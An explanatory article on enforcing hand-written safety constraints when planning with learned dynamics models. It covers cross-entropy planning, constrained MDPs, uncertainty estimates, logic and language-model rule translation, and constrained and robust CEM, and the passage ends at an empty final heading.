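# Hand-Written Safety Constraints in Planning with Learned Models

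## Planning with a learned model under safety constraints

Some automated systems choose actions by predicting their results. Before a robot moves its arm, for example, a planning program uses a model that engineers have fitted to recorded data to predict where each candidate movement would probably lead, then scores the results and picks the best. A hand-written safety constraint is a rule that people add to such a planner before any learning starts. The planner rejects every plan whose predicted course breaks the rule. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give typical examples of what such rules forbid: a robot colliding rapidly with itself or with objects around it, a car driving on the wrong side of the road, or a patient's blood glucose spiking.

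Two research communities work on this problem. Control engineers have long planned with equations of motion and explicit limits, and under known operating conditions they can often prove that the limits hold. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error on a reward signal, can handle systems whose equations are unknown, though usually without proofs. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes both approaches in one framework, with a model of the system, a cost function for the task and a set of safety constraints, each of which can be partly known beforehand and partly learned from data. Hand-written constraints on learned models are the case in which people write the constraints and most of the model is learned.

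### States, actions, rewards and the learned model

A *state* is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. An *action* is a choice the controller can make at that moment, such as how hard to brake. A *reward* is a score $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The designer chooses it so that a high total means the task went well. For the car, it could be the number of metres moved forward.

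The true dynamics are a function $f$ that determines the next state, $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$. The controller has no access to $f$, so a training procedure fits a function $\hat f$, the *learned dynamics model*, to a log of transitions. Each transition consists of a state, an action and the state that followed. Researchers tend to call $\hat f$ a world model when it is broad or works from images.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, point out that a learned dynamics model does not depend on the reward, so the same model can serve a new task in the same environment. A designer can likewise add a new prohibition later, and the planner can check it with the model it already has. Model-free reinforcement learning instead learns a *policy*, a mapping from states to actions, directly from experience. Thomas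 and colleagues observe that model-free algorithms typically cannot use a designer's knowledge of which states are unsafe.

### One planning cycle

Most planners in this literature use model predictive control (MPC), a loop in which they plan a short sequence of actions, execute only the first, observe the result and plan again. When the model is a neural network, they usually search for a good sequence with the cross-entropy method (CEM).

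1. The controller measures the current state.
2. It draws $N$ action sequences, each $H$ actions long, from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Before the first round it has nothing to go on, so $\mu$ is typically zero and $\Sigma$ the identity matrix.
3. For each sequence it runs the model forward. It feeds the current state and the first action into $\hat f$, takes the predicted next state, feeds that back in with the second action, and continues for $H$ steps. Such a chain of predictions is a *rollout*.
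4. It adds up the predicted rewards along each rollout.
5. It keeps the $K$ best sequences, the "elites", and resets $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ to their mean and covariance.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds. The final $\mu$ is the plan.
7. It executes the first action of the plan, discards the rest and returns to step 1.

Steps 2 to 6 are CEM, and the loop around them is MPC. Models that work from images use the same search but score sequences differently. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) ranks each sequence by the squared distance between the predicted final latent state (the vector into which the model compresses the camera image) and the latent state of a goal image. *LeWorldModel* (2026) uses 300 sequences per round for 30 rounds, or 9,000 rollouts per plan.

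*Bilinear World Models* (2026) notes that CEM treats the model as a black box. It needs only the model's outputs, not its derivatives. This is convenient for safety work because a designer can apply any yes-or-no test to the predicted states without making the test differentiable. However, CEM may settle on a plan that is not the best one, and *LeWorldModel* adds that it gets harder to apply as the action space grows. In an ordinary task this lowers the reward somewhat, but in a constrained task the search can fail to find a safe plan even though one exists.

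Computing time is the other limit. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) tested CEM planning with a large world model on a robot pushing a cube. Even with the search cut to a single refinement round per action, real-time control with 128 parallel rollouts required at least 16 H200 graphics processors. The paper instead used the model to train a policy.

Replanning at every step is partly a defence against the model's errors. In step 3 each prediction becomes the input to the next, so a small error early in a rollout leads to larger ones later, and the rollout can drift into states unlike any in the training log. Thomas and colleagues call this compounding error and prefer short horizons because of it. However, a planner with a short horizon cannot react to a danger beyond that horizon.

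### Adding the constraint

Let $\mathcal S_{\text{unsafe}}$ be the *unsafe set*, the states that the designer declares forbidden. Starting from the measured state $s_0$, the planner now has to solve

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}}\ \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(\hat s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat s_0=s_0,\quad \hat s_{t+1}=\hat f(\hat s_t,a_t),\quad \hat s_t\notin\mathcal S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{ for } t=1,\dots,H.$$

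The planner chooses the action sequence with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted states all stay outside the unsafe set. The constraint is meant to keep real states out of that set, but the planner applies it to predicted states.

Much of the theory uses a second formulation, the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It consists of the states, actions, dynamics and reward from above, plus a cost function $c(s,a)\ge 0$ and a budget $d$. Writing $J_g(\pi,f)$ for the expected total of a quantity $g$ when policy $\pi$ runs in the true dynamics $f$, the problem is

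$$\max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi,f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f)\le d .$$

Some papers, such as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), sum costs over a fixed number of steps. Others, such as *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), sum them over an infinite horizon and discount later costs. Both of these papers require the budget to hold for the policy in every training episode, which is much harder than meeting it only once training ends.

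The CMDP limits the average cost across episodes. Suppose the cost is 1 for every time step in the unsafe set and the budget is 0.1 per episode. A policy that spends one step there in every tenth episode meets the budget. So does a policy that avoids the unsafe set in 999 episodes and spends 100 steps there in the thousandth. Brunke and colleagues accordingly place expected-cost constraints in the weakest of their three levels of safety, which encourages compliance without guaranteeing it at each step. Only a budget of $d=0$ rules out such violations, because a nonnegative cost can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1.

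Designers could also subtract a penalty from the reward instead of using a separate constraint. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, argue against combining the two because the reward can pull a robot towards the goal while the penalty pushes it back, and the robot may oscillate at the edge of the hazard. Wendl and colleagues argue instead that a separate budget prevents an agent from using harmful behaviour to get a high score.

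### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model's prediction can be wrong for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself. *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) uses a small test world where the shortest way to the goal is a bridge with strong, random side winds. After ten thousand crossings, an agent can estimate how often the wind blows but still can't predict whether it will blow on the next crossing. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing data or knowledge. A model trained only on data from dry roads has little basis for predicting how a car brakes on ice, and collecting some data on ice would fix that.

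Confusing randomness in the environment with gaps in the model's knowledge wastes effort. Chua and colleagues warn that an exploring agent might keep choosing actions with widely scattered outcomes to learn from them, even when the scatter is only noise. Vlastelica and colleagues penalize plans that run into randomness and reward plans that visit unfamiliar states. Their safety check doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty, which is reasonable because either can lead the agent into the lava.

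An *ensemble* is a way to estimate epistemic uncertainty with little computation. Engineers train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. Chua and colleagues use five neural networks and train each on its own random resample of the log. Suppose a room heater has settings from 1 to 10, and the log contains only middling settings. At setting 5, the five networks might predict a temperature rise of 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 degrees. At setting 9, they might predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average is 3 degrees at both settings, but the standard deviation is about 0.14 at setting 5, which is in the log, and 1.4 at setting 9, which is not. Each network can also output a spread around its prediction, instead of a single number, to cover aleatoric uncertainty. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of these networks did best on every task except the simplest, balancing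 a pole on a cart.

A *Gaussian process* (GP) gets its uncertainty from a formula. It is a probability distribution over functions, and it starts with a prior guess $\mu(z)$ at the output for each input $z$ and a *kernel* $k(z,z')$, which states how strongly the output at one input bears on the output at another. After one reading $y$ at input $z_1$, with noise variance $\sigma_w^2$, the general update that Vignola and colleagues use reduces to

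$$\mu_1(z)=\mu(z)+\frac{k(z,z_1)}{k(z_1,z_1)+\sigma_w^2}\,\bigl(y-\mu(z_1)\bigr),\qquad \sigma_1^2(z)=k(z,z)-\frac{k(z,z_1)^2}{k(z_1,z_1)+\sigma_w^2}.$$

In the heater example, the prior guess is a rise of 2 degrees at every setting with variance 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the one reading is 3 degrees at setting 5. At that setting, the prediction moves to $2+1/1.25=2.8$ degrees and the variance drops to 0.2. If the kernel value between settings 5 and 9 is only 0.1, the prediction at setting 9 is 2.08 degrees with variance 0.992, so the reading has almost no effect there. More data shrinks the epistemic variance $\sigma_1^2$ but not the aleatoric variance $\sigma_w^2$.

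Gaussian processes (GPs) learn from very little data and are well suited to proofs, which is why so many of the safety theorems assume them. They struggle with abrupt changes, such as a foot striking the ground, and the computation they need grows steeply with the amount of data. A GP method slightly beat the ensemble of Chua and colleagues on the cart-pole task, but it needed too much computation to run on their three larger tasks.

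Neither method measures how wrong the model is. Five networks with the same gap in their training data can agree on a wrong prediction, and a GP with an unsuitable kernel can give a wrong prediction with low uncertainty. The safety theorems also assume that the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated set of possible outcomes contains the true outcome, always or with a stated probability. Vignola and colleagues can prove that their GP is calibrated with high probability, but only by assuming a known limit on how far the true dynamics depart from the prior guess.

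### What a designer can know in advance

Vignola and colleagues write that safe learning is ill-posed without prior knowledge, because nobody could certify even the first action as safe. This knowledge can be of quite different kinds, and it is easy to have one without the others.

A designer may know which states are forbidden, called the unsafe set, without understanding the system's dynamics. A nurse, for example, knows which glucose readings are dangerous without an equation for insulin. Thomas and colleagues ask the engineer to specify this set, but not which other states lead into it unavoidably, because that would require knowing the dynamics.

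A designer may know, at least roughly, how the system behaves. Physics or a simulator supplies a nominal model, and the designer adds a bound on its error, for instance that the brakes deliver between 4 and 7 m/s² of deceleration. Brunke and colleagues write the true dynamics as the sum of a known nominal part and an unknown part that must be learned from data.

A designer may also have *a behaviour that is already safe*, such as a slow, clumsy controller that has never caused an accident. SOOPER, a method by Wendl and colleagues, relies on such a safe policy. The learner follows its own policy as long as the safety cost so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of the future cost under the safe policy, stays below the budget. Otherwise the safe policy acts. In their experiments, the safe policy comes from earlier data or from training in a simulator, so it exists before learning on the real system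 begins, but nobody wrote it by hand.

Some systems instead learn their constraints from recorded violations. In work by Liu and colleagues, a robot has to reach a goal among hazard areas. It starts with neither a model of its own movement nor a description of the hazards, but it receives a signal when it enters one. Liu and colleagues use these signals to train a classifier that labels states as safe or unsafe. Because violations are rare in the data, a classifier that labels every state safe would be right nearly all the time, so they store safe and unsafe examples separately and limit the ratio between them in training. The method reaches near-zero violation rates, with far fewer violations during learning than the model-free methods it was compared with.

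Designers want prior constraints mainly because an agent that has to learn a prohibition from experience must first break it. Thomas and colleagues say that model-free learners "must encounter some safety violations before learning to avoid them". Records of past accidents can reduce the need for new violations, but they still depend on accidents having happened. Liu and colleagues fairly object that some prohibitions are hard to write down. For example, nobody can give a formula for which camera images show a car in an unsafe situation.

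Specifying the unsafe states in advance does not eliminate violations either. Thomas and colleagues give their algorithm the exact set of unsafe states, such as those in which a simulated robot has fallen over. The algorithm begins with random actions because it has to collect data before it can fit a model. It achieves competitive reward with fewer violations than the methods they compare it against, but it still commits some.

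### A car, a wall and a wrong number

For example, suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 10 m/s. The rule is "never touch the wall", so the unsafe set contains every state in which the car has reached the wall. Under full braking the car decelerates at 5 m/s², but its learned model predicts 6 m/s², perhaps because the log it was trained on comes from a day when the tyres were fresh.

When the car brakes fully for one second, the model predicts that it will cover 7 metres and slow to 4 m/s. It actually covers 7.5 metres and slows to 5 m/s. The rule forbids exactly the states that the designer wanted to forbid, so more data would not improve it, and the planner checks it correctly. But the planner checks it against predicted positions, and the real car needs more room to stop than the model predicts. At some distances from the wall, the planner will therefore approve a plan that ends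 in a collision.

Replanning only partly corrects the error. After that first second, the controller measures the true position and speed, which corrects the error made so far, but it then predicts the remaining seconds with 6 m/s² again. Until someone refits the model to what the brakes actually did, the designer can only allow for the error with a safety margin.

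## How safety knowledge is written as a constraint

In the car example, the rule was right and the model was wrong. Sometimes the rule is badly written instead, and a planner with a perfect model will still follow it exactly. Engineers write safety rules as regions and distances, as logical formulas, as costs with a budget, or as ordinary sentences that a language model translates into one of the other forms.

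### Regions and distances

The simplest rule gives one number a permitted range, for example that a joint of a robot arm must stay between −90 and 90 degrees. Ranges for several numbers at once make a box. A crate on a warehouse floor might occupy the positions with $1<x<2$ and $3<y<4$, and the engineer declares that box unsafe. Each of the four inequalities cuts the floor along a straight line and keeps one side. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, build more complicated unsafe sets from such cuts:

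$$\mathcal A=\bigcup_{m}\bigcap_{n}\{\,p : a_{m,n}^{\top}p<b_{m,n}\,\}.$$

Here $p$ is the vector that the rule concerns, such as a position. Each $a_{m,n}$ sets the direction of a cut, and $b_{m,n}$ sets its location. The intersection combines several cuts into one solid piece, and the union collects the pieces. With enough pieces, the formula can represent an unsafe set of any shape, but the computation may become slow.

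A distance rule, such as "stay at least $d$ away from the object at $o$", is $\|p-o\|\ge d$. The planner can receive either kind of rule as a function that is positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. The size of the function's value then measures how close a plan comes to the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

To write these rules, an engineer has to know which quantities matter and which values are safe. *Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kicki, Tateo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that has to carry a heavy object while avoiding collisions, keeping its motors within their torque limits and holding the object upright. The torque rule is an inequality and the upright rule is an equality (tilt equals zero), and both apply throughout the movement.

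The planner can check only quantities that its model predicts. If the model predicts positions but not forces, a limit on grip force has no effect. A constraint that uses fixed coordinates for a crate's location also goes out of date when somebody moves the crate.

### Logical formulas

First-order logic joins conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and can make a claim about all objects of a kind. Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate (2023), in *System III*, write a driving rule as

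$$\varphi(s)=\bigl(lb\le\|s-obj\|\bigr)\ \lor\ \bigl(v\le v_{\text{limit}}\ \land\ \|s-obj\|\le ub\bigr).$$

The car must either stay at least $lb$ from the object or, if it is within $ub$, drive no faster than $v_{\text{limit}}$. For parking they use $\forall i:\ lb\le\|s-object_i\|$, which covers any number of objects. An engineer can write that rule before knowing what will be in the car park. What the engineer must supply is a way to compute every term from a predicted state. The planner then receives a small program that returns true or false. (Rules about the order of events, such as "unlock before opening", need temporal logic.)

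"For all objects" covers only the objects on the system's list. If the camera misses a pillar, the formula can be true while the car drives into the pillar, and if the list is empty, the formula is true everywhere. Small mistakes in writing the formula also matter. For example, reversing the inequality in the parking formula would require the car to stay close to the objects.

### Costs with a budget

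A forbidden region only separates safe states from unsafe ones, whereas a cost function grades them. An engineer who specifies a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) must therefore also decide how bad one violation is compared with another, which sets the cost $c$, and how much violation is tolerable, which sets the budget $d$.

Learning algorithms often handle the budget with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight $\lambda\ge 0$ adjusted during training. They maximise $J_r-\lambda(J_c-d)$, raising $\lambda$ when the cost is over budget and lowering it when under.

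If the engineer adds all costs together, one rule's unused budget can pay for breaking another. A robot that never collides could spend its whole allowance on overloading its motors. Kicki and colleagues therefore give each constraint its own budget $\bar C_i$ and its own multiplier $\lambda_i$. After each batch of episodes with mean violation $c_i$, the logarithm of $\lambda_i$ changes by

$$\alpha\log\frac{c_i+\beta\bar C_i}{\bar C_i}.$$

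With $\beta=0.1$, the change is about $-2.3\alpha$ when there are no violations, $+0.1\alpha$ when violations equal the budget, and $+2.3\alpha$ when they are ten times the budget. The penalty applies only to the mean of the distribution from which the program samples trajectories, so individual samples can still break the rules during training.

A budget also carries little information about the situation. *VLM-SAFE* (2025), which trains a driving policy on rollouts from a learned model, objects that a CMDP only keeps the cost under a threshold and ignores the wider driving context.

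### System III: a formula that pays a reward

System III is an early attempt to combine a hand-written formula with a learned dynamics model. It trains a policy and does not search for a plan at run time. The name refers to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast, intuitive "System 1" and slow, reasoning "System 2", which the method is meant to bring together.

1. The policy chooses an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$.
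2. The learned model predicts the next state $\hat s_{t+1}$. Its training minimises the squared error between predicted and actual next states.
3. A program evaluates the formula on the prediction. The constraint reward $r^c_t$ is 1 if $\varphi(\hat s_{t+1})$ is true and 0 if it is false.
4. The algorithm adds this to the environment's own reward, $r_t=r^e_t+r^c_t$, and updates the policy to earn more of the total.

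The running example is a robot on a slippery 20-by-20 grid that has to cross a bridge between unsafe cells. A move succeeds 85% of the time and otherwise takes the robot to a random cell nearby. The formula is $lb\le\|s-unsafe\|$, so the robot earns a compliance reward whenever the model predicts that it will stay at least $lb$ from the unsafe cells. Early in training, however, the model predicts that every move succeeds, so the robot earns compliance rewards for steps that may take it off the bridge.

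Barez and colleagues also tested the method on three robots in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with hazards. They compared it with PPO and TRPO, two standard model-free algorithms, and with versions of both that use a Lagrange multiplier. Return and compliance are averaged over three random seeds and normalised separately, so that 1 means the highest return on one measure and full compliance on the other.

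| Method | Mean return | Constraint satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| TRPO | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| System III | 0.75 | 0.95 |

System III had higher constraint satisfaction and higher returns than both Lagrangian baselines. The PPO-Lagrangian row is doubtful, because its satisfaction of 0.83 and return of 0.15 can't be averages of the paper's results by robot, which range from 0.59 to 0.73 for satisfaction and from 0.21 to 0.88 for return. The TRPO-Lagrangian and System III rows roughly match their breakdowns by robot, so the comparison between those two is more reliable.

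A satisfaction of 0.95 still leaves a violation rate of 0.05, and the design allows for that because it rewards compliance, so a large enough task reward can outweigh a violation. Suppose a safe route of ten steps earns 5 for the task and 10 for compliance, for a total of 15. A shortcut, also of ten steps, breaks the rule once and earns 7 for the task and 9 for compliance, for a total of 16, so the agent learns to take the shortcut. If the designer raises the compliance reward to 3 per step, the safe route scores higher, 35 to 34, but a shortcut worth 9 for the task would again score higher than the safe route. A planner with a hard constraint discards the shortcut before comparing rewards. The compliance reward also accumulates with time, so an agent can collect it by standing still somewhere safe. Once training ends, no component of System III checks an action before the robot carries it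 out.

The single reward also does not show which requirement the robot violated. Barez and colleagues report that the agents in Safety Gym received only the compliance reward, and that the formula for a task with a goal button requires the robot to stay near the button and away from hazards, so a robot too far from the button earns 0, the same as a robot inside a hazard.

Barez and colleagues suggest that their method offers a solution to "outer alignment", the problem of giving a system an objective that matches what its designers want. The method could solve this only if the formula contained everything the designers want, and writing such a formula is the hard part of the problem.

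### Rules in ordinary language

Many people who know what a robot should avoid can't write formulas. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, mention a nurse who tells a delivery robot to be quiet around a patient's bed, and a homeowner who tells a robot vacuum to keep out from under a standing desk. In their system, the language model GPT-4o turns the instruction into a form with five fields: the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. A camera system locates the object, and a safety filter enforces the resulting region or speed limit.

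Other systems have a language model write the safety constraint as a function. Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Do That!*, have it write Python functions that a conventional search algorithm can call, and report full compliance in several simulated scenarios. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), the language model writes a cost function that returns 0 for safe observations and 1 for unsafe ones. It is prompted to be a little conservative and to count near misses as unsafe.

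When a safety constraint is written as a formula, a program can check a plan against it mechanically, and the check is reliable provided that the formula is right. Asking a language model whether the plan is safe would be simpler, but the model can misjudge it. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 on simulated household tasks. The model recognised 95% of the safe runs, but for nearly 83% of the unsafe ones it either missed the danger or misidentified it.

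How often it is right depends heavily on the task.

- Balyo and Chrpa (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models translate the goals of video game testers into PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems. All were correct more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%. These were goals in a narrow domain, not safety rules.
- Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4o twelve navigation instructions five times each. It filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other 8.
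- Zhan and colleagues had models translate household safety rules into temporal logic and tested whether each formula was logically equivalent to a reference formula. GPT-5.5 managed this for 71.4% of rules, Claude Opus 4.7 for 76.4%, the older Claude Sonnet 4 for 82.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 84.5%. Three of the four small open models that they tested scored below 2% or produced nothing usable.
- Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning. They call specification the bottleneck of the field, but rate the certainty of seven of its nine main findings as very low.

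These figures measure different things, so the gap between 25% and 96% doesn't measure progress or disagreement. Translation seems to work best when the target is small, like a form with five fields, or the domain is narrow. Newer models were not reliably better at it in Zhan and colleagues' test. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of rules. If a model gets each rule right with probability 0.764, and mistakes are independent, it gets all five rules in a set right only 26% of the time.

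The kind of error matters too. GPT-4o's eight requests for clarification took some of the user's time but put no wrong rule into the planner. In Zhan and colleagues' test, by contrast, GPT-5.5 made no syntax errors, yet 28.4% of its formulas meant something different from the reference. Suppose the rule is "whenever the stove is on, it must later go off", but the translation applies only to the first moment of the plan. A plan that turns the stove on at the third step and leaves it on would satisfy the translated rule. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a similar error, in which a formula looks like the correct pattern but is true under the wrong conditions. It also reports that requirements with a clear trigger and response were easier to translate, while some short and simple-looking ones were hard.

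Automatic repair mostly catches harmless mistakes. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one-sentence constraints to standard planning puzzles, such as a rule that moving the red block means moving the yellow block immediately afterwards. This often halved the share of correct plans, and reduced it by around 30% even for the strongest model, Gemini-3-Flash. After the models revised their code up to three times using the solver's error messages, the remaining mistakes were mainly errors of meaning, because a solver can report a missing bracket but cannot detect that a valid formula expresses the wrong rule.

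Repairing a plan can remove part of what the user asked for. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), a user wants two trucks to drive to their targets in parallel. After the checker reports a possible collision, the language model may send one truck after the other. The new plan is safe and passes every formal check, but the paper counts it as a failure because the trucks no longer drive in parallel.

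Rules that are reasonable individually may also be impossible to satisfy together once a model has made them rigid. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that the planner then finds no solution. Feng and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem with vague instructions such as "be extra careful near stairs". Their simulated robot never broke the rule but reached its goal in only 60% of runs, because the forbidden region was too large or the filter kept overriding the robot.

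Zhan and colleagues report that models which translate rules more accurately also make safer plans, and conclude that a model must understand the rules to plan safely. This is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, because the small models in the sample did badly at both tasks and may simply be less capable in general.

### When the rule itself is wrong

A flawless translation still leaves the possibility that the original rule was bad. Three such failures are common enough to work through.

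Suppose a delivery robot has rules about tables and chairs but none about the power cable on the floor. A route around everything is 8 metres long, and a route across the cable is 6 metres. If the reward favours short routes, the robot drives over the cable every time. The planner picks the best plan the rules permit, so it will choose a route through a hazard the engineer forgot whenever that route scores higher. This happened on a real robot in Feng and colleagues' office experiment, where a baseline that enforced only collision avoidance avoided every obstacle but headed under the standing desk because that way was shorter.

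*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) keeps a growing library of written safety rules and selects the relevant ones for each task. The paper acknowledges that the selection may omit critical rules or fail to cover a previously unseen hazard. To address this, a second model inspects plans, sends them back for correction and adds new rules to the library. This should help with hazards the second model recognises, but it can miss some too.

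Engineers want to prevent injury, but a planner can't check for injury, so they set a threshold on something measurable, which can be a poor proxy for harm. Under the rule "no faster than 1 m/s near people", an empty 20 kg cart may carry up to $\tfrac12\cdot 20\cdot 1^2=10$ joules of energy, while the same cart loaded to 200 kg may carry 100 joules. The rule also doesn't distinguish between 1.01 m/s and 3 m/s, since both break the limit. If speed earns reward, the planner will choose exactly 1 m/s, the permitted speed with the smallest margin. Adding the cart's mass to the rule would help if the state includes it.

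The nurse's request to "be quiet" has the same problem, because Feng and colleagues' form has no field for noise. The language model has to express the request as a distance or a speed limit, so a robot with a squeaky wheel can comply by rolling slowly past the bed while still making noise.

A CMDP budget limits only an average over episodes, so a policy can meet it and still have rare but severe episodes. Suppose the budget is one violation per episode, where a violation is one second of motor overload. Over 100 episodes, one policy overloads the motor for one second every time, and another overloads it for ten seconds in only 10 of them. If the motor tolerates one second of overload but burns out after five, the first policy does no damage and the second destroys ten motors. Both policies meet the budget because the tenth second of overload counts the same as the first.

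Concentrated violations can also affect particular people. If the ten bad episodes are the ten visits to one hospital ward, the average is the same, but the patients there are much worse off. Separate budgets for each ward would reveal this, just as Kicki and colleagues' separate budgets keep a robot from trading collision violations against torque violations. For the motor, the engineer could cap the overload in every episode, or limit the probability that an episode contains more than two seconds of it. The second policy would fail either test, but someone has to realise that harm grows faster than the number of violations before writing such a limit.

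### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Rules are easy to get wrong, so engineers could instead let a robot infer them from people who already behave safely. Chou and colleagues developed a method for this. A person who steers a drone from one point to another usually takes an efficient path. If the path bends where a straight line would have been more efficient, something probably blocked the way.

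Chou and colleagues assume that each demonstration is, at least approximately, *locally optimal*, meaning that no small change would improve it without breaking a constraint. Such paths satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a known set of equations in which a constraint can affect the path only where the path touches the constraint's boundary. The engineer supplies the general form of the unsafe set, for instance "a union of boxes", and leaves its dimensions $\theta$ unspecified. A solver then looks for values of $\theta$ that make all the demonstrations locally optimal.

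Usually many values of $\theta$ fit. The method therefore certifies a state as safe only if it is safe under every $\theta$ that fits, and as unsafe only if it is unsafe under every one. To test a state, the solver searches for a fitting $\theta$ under which the state is unsafe. If none exists, the state must be safe, given the method's assumptions. A second search, for a fitting $\theta$ under which the state is safe, certifies unsafe states in the same way. If both searches find a match, the answer is "unsure".

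Suppose the unsafe set is a single interval along a wall, and the demonstrations establish that it begins at 2 metres and that position 5 is safe. The interval then ends somewhere between 2 and 5. Position 1 is safe because it comes before the interval, and position 6 is safe because a single interval can't stop before 5 and resume. Position 3 could be safe or unsafe. However, if there are two obstacles, position 6 may be unsafe despite the guarantee. The guarantee depends on the form the engineer chose for the unsafe set, although Chou and colleagues also describe a variant that adds boxes until the set fits the demonstrations.

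The method replaces only part of the engineer's knowledge. Someone still has to choose which quantities the constraint covers, and a rule about positions can't capture that the demonstrator was also avoiding noise. The demonstrators also have to obey the true constraints. If one of them drives over the cable without noticing, the method marks that spot as safe.

Chou and colleagues' method can handle hazards that nobody mentioned more safely than a hand-written list, which permits everything it doesn't forbid. The method can return "unsure" for places about which the demonstrations carry no information, and a cautious planner can avoid those places, though this makes routes longer and sometimes leaves no route at all.

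## How the planner's search enforces a constraint

In the cross-entropy method (CEM), the obvious place to enforce a rule is the choice of elites, the plans around which the program draws its next batch. After testing each plan's predicted states against the rule, the program can subtract a penalty from the reward of every violating plan or discard those plans. It can also rank plans by how well they satisfy the rule and use reward only once enough plans satisfy it.

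### Constrained CEM

A penalty is easy to add, but it puts safety and reward on one scale. Wen and Topcu (2018) object in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a designer can usually accept a plan that earns slightly less reward than the best one, but even a small constraint violation may do serious damage.

Discarding plans that break the rule puts the rule first, and some earlier motion planners worked this way. However, if every plan in a batch breaks the rule, the planner has no plans left to refit its distribution to. It also loses the difference between a near miss and a head-on collision, which would have helped guide the search.

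In each round, constrained CEM sorts the samples by expected cost. If fewer than $k$ samples meet the budget, the $k$ with the lowest expected cost become the elites, whatever their reward. Otherwise, the elites are the $k$ samples with the highest reward among those that meet the budget.

Wen and Topcu sampled whole policies rather than action sequences, and tested their method, constrained CEM, on a simulated robot with four combinations of objective and constraint. It found policies within the constraint every time. In one of the four tasks, they also ran TRPO with a fixed penalty of 100. TRPO's policies either broke the constraint or were much more cautious than it required, and even those that met the constraint scored lower than constrained CEM's.

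The ranking steers the search towards safe policies but doesn't confine it to them. When Wen and Topcu started from a policy that already met the constraint, the search left the safe region early in training and came back later. Their convergence theorem holds in the limit of infinitely many rounds, and even then the result may be only a local optimum.

### The robust cross-entropy method

Liu and colleagues ranked action sequences in a similar way, using model predictive control (MPC) with a learned model. Their robust cross-entropy method (RCE) works as follows at every time step.

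1. It draws 500 action sequences, each 8 actions long.
2. It runs each sequence through every network in an ensemble of four or five.
3. It averages the predicted reward over the $B$ networks but takes the worst prediction for the constraint. With $c(s)=1$ in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, a sequence gets
$$\hat r=\sum_t 0.98^{t}\,\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B} r(\hat s^{\,b}_{t+1}),\qquad \hat c=\sum_t 0.4^{t}\,\max_b\, c(\hat s^{\,b}_{t+1}).$$
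4. It collects the feasible plans, those for which no network predicts a violation at any step.
5. If there are any, it keeps the 12 with the highest reward, or all of them if there are fewer than 12.
6. If there are none, it keeps the 12 plans with the lowest $\hat c$.
7. It refits the sampling distribution to the plans it kept and repeats, for about eight rounds or until the kept plans are nearly identical.
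8. It executes the first action of the highest-reward plan among those it kept last.

Step 3 uses the worst case because a search selects for the model's mistakes. Suppose only 50 of the 500 plans are safe, and a single network wrongly passes 2% of the other 450. Those nine plans probably cut through the hazard and so have high rewards, and all nine may end up among the 12 elites. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) also warns that optimisers seek out inputs for which a learned model wrongly predicts large returns or complete safety. If all five networks have to pass a plan, fewer mistakes get through, unless the networks make the same ones.

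When the search finds no safe plan, steps 6 and 8 make the robot act on the most rewarding of the 12 least bad plans rather than stop. The chosen plan need not be the least bad one. Because of the factor 0.4, a violation at the first predicted step counts as 1, while violations at all the later steps together count as only about 0.67, so the fallback favours plans that delay contact. This is sensible if the next replanning finds a way out, but if there is no way out, it only postpones the collision.

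### Why a penalty can pull the search into the hazard

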